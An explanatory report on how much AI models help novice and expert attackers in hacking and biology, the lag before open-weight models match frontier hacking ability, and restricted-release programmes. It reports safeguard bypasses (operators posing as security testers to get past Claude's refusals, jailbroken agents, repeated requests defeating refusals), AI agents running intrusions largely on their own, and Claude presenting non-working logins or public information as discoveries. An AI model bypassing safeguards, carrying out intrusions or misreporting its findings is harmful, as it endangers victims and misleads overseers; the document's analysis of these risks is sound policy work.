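Most people who read about a dangerous finding lack the know-how to use it. An AI model can supply some of that know-how by answering questions, writing an exploit and fixing it when it fails. *Uplift* is how much a tool, such as an AI model, increases what an attacker can do.

The case for publishing depends on which attackers AI helps more. In the invented example, silence caused 1,100 units of harm and publication 910. If AI lets each elite attacker do twice as much damage, silence causes 2,100 units and publication 1,290, so publishing prevents far more harm than before. If AI instead lets half of the mass attackers use a published description, as a ready-made tool did earlier, publication does more harm than silence. If both changes happen together, publication reduces harm from 2,100 units to 1,770, or by 16 percent, close to the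 original 17 percent.

### Novices and experts

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) introduced the distinction between helping novices and helping experts into the debate about AI and biology. Sandbrink expected large language models mainly to lower barriers, letting more people do what specialists already can. He expected biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help design proteins, mainly to raise the ceiling, meaning the worst harm a skilled group could cause. Together, the two kinds of tool might let many more people cause that greater harm.

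Sandbrink illustrated how AI could lower barriers with the case of Seiichi Endo, the virologist who ran Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme. One theory is that the programme failed because Endo did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces, which a chatbot could have explained in 2023. Sandbrink thought that AI would help with unwritten tricks that people can put into words, but hardly at all with manual skills such as pipetting. He also noted that AI might make the work look achievable and so persuade more people to try. He called most of these risks speculative.

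OpenAI and Anthropic make a similar distinction between weak and strong attackers in their policies on when a model needs stronger safeguards. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "High" threshold for biology if it gave novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. One way to reach the "Critical" threshold was to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. In Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, the lower threshold was significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher threshold was substantial help for a state weapons programme with moderate resources and its own experts.

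OpenAI's thresholds for hacking in the same document were based on what a model can do by itself. A model reached "High" if it could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. This makes sense for software, where a model can enter commands as well as suggest them. An attacker who gives the whole job to a model needs less skill than one who asks it for advice.

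Even with good data, the answer to "who gains more" can depend on how gain is measured. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of a successful attack from 1 percent to 10 percent, and an expert's from 60 percent to 80 percent. The novice's chance rises tenfold and the expert's by a third, but the expert gains more in percentage points, 20 compared with nine. Among 50,000 novices and 20 experts, AI would add 4,500 successful novices and four successful experts. If a successful expert does as much harm as a thousand successful novices, the two groups add roughly equal harm.

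### The hacking trial that aged in a few months

Measuring uplift requires comparing similar people with and without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports such a comparison, made for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers set security challenges for 157 people of different skill levels and gave half access to AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

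The challenges included three complete attack chains. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technical participants. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI, and most differences were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, which suggests that AI helped them get started more than it helped them finish. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of those people needed at least three follow-ups, so the trial measured the effect of models with their safeguards on.

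RAND published these results on May 28, 2026, and four weeks later released a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program in which Anthropic's models run commands and react to the results. With the models available in April 2026, Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Participants in the first trial had been given eight hours. The researchers' instructions to Claude Code contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process froze.

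Sperisen and colleagues conclude that a script kiddie no longer has to wait for a skilled programmer to write an exploit for a known flaw, because an AI agent can write and run one on request. If that holds outside the laboratory, it removes the barrier that made announcing a flaw less dangerous than releasing a tool for it. The share of newly informed attackers who can use what is published, *a*, would then be nearly the same for a written description as for a finished program.

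The follow-up is weaker evidence about people than the trial, because no novices took part. It tested an agent supervised by researchers who deliberately gave simple instructions. The target systems also had no defenders trying to detect or stop the attack. The result mainly concerns understanding a flaw and building a working exploit, the two steps at which most mass attackers drop out. It is much weaker evidence about avoiding detection, and no evidence about making money afterwards. Neither study tested members of an elite group, so a smaller gain for "technical participants" does not show what AI does for an intelligence agency.

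### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

Anthropic can see some of what real attackers ask its models to do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only banned accounts with enough detail to compare against ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 actions.

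They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up ratings of the attacker, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the observed or possible impact. They added the ratings because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built a dangerous program but not yet used it. A high score therefore doesn't show that an account's attacks worked.

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. The analysts also checked whether skilled attackers had the highest scores. When they separated the skill rating from the rest of the score, the correlation between the two was only 0.28, so differences in skill account for roughly 8 percent of the variation in the other ratings. ITPro's *These sorts of post-compromise techniques used to be restricted to actors* reports that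 the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

| What attackers used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Getting past defences | 84.4% |
| Writing malicious software | 67% |
| Collecting data from a victim's system | 55.9% |
| Moving from one machine to others in a network | 6.5% |

The 54 accounts in the last row had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues call this kind of movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. Some of the difference may come from the scoring itself, because they also describe this movement as one of the most heavily weighted activities. The count is still useful because it shows how few attackers used AI this way. Most of the evidence from these accounts concerns building and hiding tools, and much less concerns what happens after a break-in.

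Guru and colleagues infer that attackers are doing riskier things without becoming more skilled. Their data fit this, but a weak correlation between skill and risk doesn't measure how much Claude helped, because nobody knows what the 832 attackers would have done without it. The sample also includes only people Anthropic caught, so it would miss a skilled group that divides its requests among several companies or runs a model on its own computers. If the skilled attackers in the sample are mostly the careless ones, the correlation will look weaker than it is among attackers in general.

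The rise from 33 to 56 percent has a similar problem. The analysts acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also report that requests for help finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 percent between the two halves, while requests for help with phishing (deceptive messages) fell by 8.6 percent. This shift makes a real change more likely, though the percentages are small compared with the jump in the scores.

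### A state campaign and a criminal with little skill

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one sequence, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack.

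AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the criminal case. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group used at least two commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon's analysts rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium, which is roughly the border between the mass group and the middle tier.

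| | State-sponsored group, 2025 | FortiGate attacker, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | people chose about 30 organisations | scripts searched the internet for any exposed firewall |
| Getting in | Claude found flaws and wrote the attack code | scripts tried commonly reused passwords |
| Making tools | people built a framework connecting Claude to free hacking tools | AI wrote scripts in several programming languages |
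| Moving through the network | Claude tried stolen logins after a person approved | AI wrote step-by-step plans, and the attacker struggled when conditions differed |
| Avoiding detection | people posed as security testers to get past Claude's refusals | the attacker left plans and victims' data on an open server |
| Using the results | Claude sorted the data; people decided what to take and gave other teams access | the attacker went for backup systems, perhaps to prepare for ransomware |

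AI did much of the routine work in both cases, but the spies could also cope with its mistakes. Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information as a major discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. The FortiGate attacker could not repair failed exploits, and moved on to easier victims when a network was well defended.

The FortiGate case, in which an attacker used AI to help break into 600 firewalls, is often and rightly cited as a warning about AI in the hands of amateurs. The attacker got in through weak passwords, without exploiting any vulnerability in the firewalls. The attacker also tried to use several published flaws in other products, according to the notes, but most attempts failed because the systems were patched or the flaw did not apply. In early 2026, AI helped this attacker reach many more victims but did little to turn published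 flaws into successful attacks.

Later cases suggest that agents soon needed less help. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a novice who used AI agents to break into 14 companies. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Reuters, October 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who broke into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, and left almost all of the work to AI. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, who watched it happen, called it evidence that commercially available agents can complete complex intrusions without human intervention. But leaving the work to an agent does not prove that the hacker lacked skill, and Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took.

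Another campaign shows that an unskilled attacker may still put in a lot of effort. *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the security company SOCRadar traced attacks on more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls to a French speaker with little technical ability. The AI supplied the scanners and exploits, but the hacker typed 1,801 instructions in nine days, or about 200 a day.

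Most of these criminals were discovered because they were careless. The FortiGate attacker and the French speaker left their files on open servers, and Fagerland found the Chinese speaker while scanning for exposed copies of Cairn, a free program for running AI agents. Careful attackers do not turn up in such searches, so the public cases probably overstate weak attackers' share of AI-assisted hacking.

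Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop summarises its conclusion as saying that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. In one case, a group of Chinese undergraduates ran what amounted to a workshop for exploits, which would have been surprising a few years ago. But the company says these are its most notable and novel cases and "aren't typical misuse", according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. "Removed" also seems too strong, because state agencies still have legal protection, access to communications networks and analysts who can use what they steal, none of which a criminal can get from a chatbot.

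### The case that strong attackers gain more

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which draws on classified intelligence as well as public sources, has leaned more towards the view that AI favours strong attackers. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, predicted that in the near term only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, because they had the money, expertise and training data. Novices would improve too, but "from a low base". The NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, so skilled people would have to stay involved.

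An earlier forecast, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), gives more detail on each step. It estimated the uplift AI would give three kinds of attacker over the next two years. The numbers here represent its verbal ratings, from 0 for no uplift to 4 for significant uplift.

| Activity | Most capable states | Other states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less skilled attackers |
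|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Deceiving people and stealing passwords | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Making malicious software and exploits | possibly 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Moving through a network | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copying out data | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Even in this forecast, the weakest attackers gain most in the first two rows. The NCSC's two claims are compatible, because novices can improve the most at simple tasks while states keep their lead at difficult ones. The forecast for the fourth row was not very accurate. By February 2026 the FortiGate attacker had used AI-written plans inside victims' networks and copied several organisations' complete databases of login details.

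The prediction that skilled people would stay involved fits the state campaign of 2025, in which humans approved each important step. It fits the October 2026 break-ins less well if Fagerland is right that the agents needed no human help. However, breaking into a company website may not count as an advanced attack.

CNAS (2025) argued that strong attackers might gain more because the most capable models are becoming more expensive to run on hard problems. A rich attacker can spend heavily on a few valuable targets, while defenders have to protect everything. RAND's $20 bill does not refute this, since it paid for solutions to fairly standard problems, and an agency might be willing to pay $20 million for a way into one ministry.

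Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of experts has done the most to stop cyber operations from having strategic effects, and that AI relieves this shortage. If AI takes over 80 to 90 percent of the labour in each operation, the same staff could run roughly five to ten times as many. The true increase would be smaller if people still had to check the AI's work, find worthwhile targets and read all the stolen data.

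Judgement may matter as much as money. CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets* reports a study of ten scenarios by two Israeli security companies. AI agents attacked quickly and cheaply when a person gave them a clear target, but did much worse when they had to choose targets and set priorities themselves. This favours attackers who know what they want and can tell when an agent is wasting its time, which matches the difference between the spies and the FortiGate attacker.

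In 2026 the NCSC focused more on published flaws. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the centre now expects attackers will probably use AI by 2028 to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. The centre's head, Richard Horne, has also warned that the most advanced AI already lets adversaries find and exploit vulnerabilities at scale, according to The Record. Old equipment is often hard to patch, so publishing its flaws may barely reduce exposure. Many groups could become able to exploit those flaws, but hostile states are currently behind most attacks on British infrastructure, according to RUSI's headline.

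The evidence so far suggests that AI helps weak attackers more with steps it can complete on its own, and strong attackers more with steps where someone has to direct it or use the results. AI can increasingly complete the steps of understanding a published flaw and building an exploit. These two steps matter more to a finder deciding whether to publish, because they determine how many readers become attackers.

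### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, an attacker needs laboratory skill as well as instructions. The research organisation Active Site tested whether AI could make up for a lack of laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 could use AI and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. They worked alone, received goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

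The trial used three core tasks to represent making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a kind that laboratories use to carry genes. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without it. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

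Other results favour AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 percent of the others, and the AI group's successes came about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raises the chance of success in a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The 95 percent range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have no effect.

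The AI group did comparatively well at growing cells, which takes sterile technique and practice at judging cells by eye, but struggled with DNA assembly, partly because the sequences and materials the models gave were often incorrect. This is not quite the pattern Sandbrink expected. The novices also had trouble recognising bad advice. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

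AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. That is an increase by a factor of about three and a half; the study's figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Even with AI, novices got most of the answers wrong. These tasks tested understanding and planning, whereas the laboratory trial also tested whether people could carry out a plan.

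The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. Their makers had switched off the safety filters, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result, but the models are now well over a year old. RAND's follow-up shows that a finding of little uplift in hacking can quickly go out of date. Biology may change more slowly, because an agent that can type commands still cannot do physical laboratory work unless its user has a laboratory robot. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

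They also provided the laboratory and the materials, and let people practise each task separately. A real attacker would have to obtain everything in secret, combine the steps and turn the product into a weapon. The trial does not show whether AI helps with any of that. According to WDBO, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. This shows that some people make worrying requests, but not how far they would have got.

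None of these trials gave AI to one group of leading experts and withheld it from another, so they provide no evidence about the higher thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic set. The lack of evidence about experts matters for software too. If intelligence agencies use AI to find many more secret flaws, *p* for the elite group rises, and publication becomes more worthwhile. But agencies do not announce their results, and a finder who sees only the novices' progress would underestimate what the strongest attackers already know.

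## How long frontier AI capabilities stay with a few

A few companies build the strongest AI models and decide who may use them first. Other developers match those models some months later, and some release theirs as *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The *capability lag* is the time between a model first reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. During the lag, defenders who are given access by the developer can search for flaws with a model that most attackers lack.

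### Releasing a model and publishing a flaw

Publishing a flaw tells attackers about one weakness in one program, whereas a model can find thousands. The Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, reported that its open-weight model GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities, some about 40 years old, in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

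A model also supplies some of the know-how that a text leaves out. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model worked out what the fixes repaired and built a web page that could read the files and steal the saved passwords of any Firefox user who opened it. It did this for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026).

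Publishing a flaw raises the share of attackers who can use that flaw. In the formula, releasing a model raises *a*, the share of newly informed attackers who can act, for every flaw published afterwards. It also raises *p*, prior knowledge, for unpublished flaws, because attackers can use the model to find flaws and keep them secret.

Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) points out that a developer loses all these options once the weights are public. Users can remove the model's refusals and share copies. Defenders can patch a published flaw, but they can respond to a released model only by fixing the flaws it can find, one at a time.

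Defenders can download the same model, run it without sending their code to another company, adapt it to their own systems, and rely on it not to change. Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Costs fall while the leaders advance

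Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why powerful models tend to start with a few developers and then spread. Better chips and better training methods lower the cost of reaching a given level of ability. More developers can then afford that level (the "access effect"), and each developer gets a better model for the same money (the "performance effect").

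Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model able to write exploits costs $100 million to train, and that the cost halves every year. After three years it costs $12.5 million, which many more organisations can afford. A company that still spends $100 million can by then do the equivalent of eight times as much training, so it stays ahead with a better model even as the ability to write exploits spreads.

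A lead in AI capabilities does not by itself protect anyone. A criminal trying to break into a hospital's unpatched server needs only a model good enough for that task, however much better the best model is. The lead helps only if someone uses the better model to find and fix the hospital's weaknesses first.

The argument is about the cost of training, which attackers seldom pay. Once a developer has released a model's weights, users pay only to run it. AISI compared running costs at the developers' advertised prices. One full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 (the model before GLM-5.3) and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. The DeepSeek model did not get as far as the others. On shorter tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, it cost 28 cents per task and Opus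 4.5 cost $12.50.

### How far behind open-weight models are at hacking

AISI measured the lag in two ways. It gave the models 70 short tasks in skills such as finding vulnerabilities and taking programs apart to see how they work. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight needed more than ten years' experience. AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

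GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI concluded that recent open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

The institute trusts the network result less because it comes from only a few simulated networks, with no defenders trying to stop the attack. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open-weight models, since it did not tune them for the tasks. The models' safeguards hardly interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but repeating the request a few times was enough to get past the refusal.

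In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 7 months. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's index of hacking ability, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162) (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

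Epoch's figure looks longer than AISI's partly because the two organisations count differently. AISI counts from the release of the closed model to the release of the open one. Epoch counted back from October, two months after Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 was about four to six months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives both counts for a later Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a general index of ability. It was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

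A lag in months also doesn't show how much difference those months make. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) describes two tests, the simulated network and ExploitBench, in which a model must develop exploits for 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites.

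| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities exploited far enough to run the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in the simulated network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3, the best open-weight model tested up to then, never completed the most dangerous kind of exploit, but it finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody gave it a way in. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so an ordinary customer of the American companies would have got less help than the table suggests.

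Raschka puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind in general ability at its release, so its weak hacking scores are surprising. The Decoder suggests that *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain them. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of that work. If this is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of hacking ability to open ones, though a developer can still directly train an open model to hack.

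GLM-5.3 came out weeks later and did much better. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open-weight rivals look dangerous, but Epoch's score for GLM-5.3 also puts it close to Mythos Preview.

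Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can train on the questions or on similar ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis comparing public and private tests, concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost half. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, avoided part of this problem by using flaws with no public description or fix, including some they had reported privately. On a scale from 0 to 1, GLM-5.3 scored 0.593 for attack and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 0.600.

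This result doesn't show that the lag had vanished. The test covered only five pieces of software, which Heldt and colleagues chose because they knew them well. GLM-5.3 and Opus 5 also used different programs to carry out their commands, which can affect the scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.133 and Kimi K3 scored 0.519, so the test ranks models very differently from the joint British and American one. Anthropic also had a stronger model than Opus 5 by then. The result does suggest that GLM-5.3's ability doesn't come only from memorizing published exploits.

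Together, these measurements suggest that an open-weight model reaches a given level of hacking ability roughly four to seven months after the first closed model does. AISI doesn't claim to know whether the gap will keep narrowing. All the measurements start from a model's public release or announcement, but the developer may have had the same ability in private before that.

### Telling defenders first

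*Restricted release* means giving a model to chosen users before, or instead of, releasing it to everyone. When a researcher reports a flaw privately to a vendor, the vendor gets time to fix it. Restricted release is meant to allow time to fix all the flaws a model can find.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip and network equipment makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Mosk notes that all are based in the United States and that they include many of the largest producers of operating systems, browsers and network equipment. The partners could use the model to defend their own software and open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100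 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

At launch, Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that maintain critical software. IBM announced in May that it had joined, and on June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

Firms based in or controlled from China or Russia could never join, because Anthropic bars them from all its models. This excluded Huawei, Lenovo and Kaspersky, the Russian company that discovered Operation Triangulation. Independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' software did not get access either, although vendors credited about 7,200 such people and teams in 2024.

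OpenAI's comparable programme is called Daybreak. Like Anthropic, OpenAI offers vetted security professionals versions of its models with fewer restrictions on hacking, and blocks high-risk requests in the public versions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies make organisations register before they can use the models best at exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai then let anyone download them.

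In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made the general case for using the lag, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments cannot stop a capability from spreading for long, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling and they would need ever more intrusive control over who owns computers and what people do with them. But once the first model with a dangerous ability appears, society knows that many others will follow and can use the time before they do to strengthen its defences.

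This plan's value depends on how much defenders can fix before the lag ends. As an invented example, suppose defenders use a new model to find and patch a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, and users take two months to install each patch.

| Lag | Flaws patched by the time attackers get such a model | Flaws for which users have installed the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 65% | 57% |
| 7 months | 52% | 41% |
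| 4 months | 34% | 19% |

Shortening the lag from ten months to four cuts the protected share by two-thirds, because installation still takes two months, which is half of the shorter lag. In biology, defenders could do less with the same few months. Companies could start screening orders for genetic material in that time, but scientists could hardly develop and distribute a new vaccine.

### Objections to a head start for a few

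Restricted release protects some countries better than others. Glasswing led its member firms to disclose many more flaws than firms without access, and Mosk warns that the programme makes software security uneven between countries. Any weakness in Chinese products also affects users outside China, since a hospital anywhere may use Huawei's equipment or Lenovo's computers. If a Western agency has a comparable model and the makers of those products don't, the head start also helps attackers.

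Independent researchers made up for some of this. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other vendors' products. More of them also received credit for finding flaws in Chinese products. They had moved to software that Mythos had not yet searched, but they had weaker tools.

Slow patching is a more serious problem. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them. Mosk found no sign that vendors took longer to fix reported flaws, but his data don't show when users installed the fixes. Each patch also gives attackers information, as the Firefox experiment showed. A defender with a better model who publishes a fix may therefore help an attacker with a worse model until the fix reaches users.

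Some repairs also fail. Heldt and colleagues found that another exploit still worked in 92 of 524 checks made after a defending AI had blocked the original one. Some of these checks tested unfinished repairs. In a related experiment, an attacking AI that could read the defender's changes won 115 of 117 rounds. A round also counted as a win if the repair broke the program, so not all of these were successful attacks. Still, measuring a head start by the number of patches overstates the protection if many of them don't work.

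Restricted release also fails if somebody steals or copies the model. An intelligence agency that stole the weights of Mythos Preview in April would have had no lag, and good reason to keep the theft secret. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, requires no break-in. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Mythos Preview was harder to distil than those two models because few people could use it.

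Other developers can also catch up on their own, and restricting one company's model doesn't stop them. A company that holds its model back may then lose customers to one that doesn't, and defenders without access may get their first capable model at the same time as attackers.

Lambert has questioned whether the restriction was needed. In the autumn of 2026 he argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, the world "would have been more or less fine". He wrote that GLM-5.3 was about as capable, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of new harm. He also pointed out that the attacker in the Firefox example would still have to get people to visit the page.

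Lambert's comparison doesn't account for the more than four months that the Glasswing firms had spent fixing flaws with Mythos before GLM-5.3 came out. If GLM-5.3 then did little damage, that could mean that such models are less dangerous than people feared, or that the head start worked. A release in April would have reached attackers before most of those fixes existed. After the October attacks, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was now nervous about it.

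### The dispute over cryptography

In December 2026 the same disagreement arose over a finding that its discoverers did not want to publish at all. On December 2, three US federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Cryptography uses mathematics to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they wrote that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies wrote that they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods that rely on different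 mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies named no algorithm, have restricted access to the findings, and will not publish their methods. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that, according to the joint government announcement, there was no immediate and widespread threat, but that the NSA, in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both could be accurate if exploiting the flaws takes resources that only a state has. A few elite attackers might then be able to read government secrets long before criminals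 could steal from bank accounts.

Before any of this became public, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Faisal adds that neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed the report. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. He writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

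Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she argues that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She favours careful disclosure. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she also wants organisations to prepare faster for the change to post-quantum methods, though she does not think the findings show current encryption is failing.

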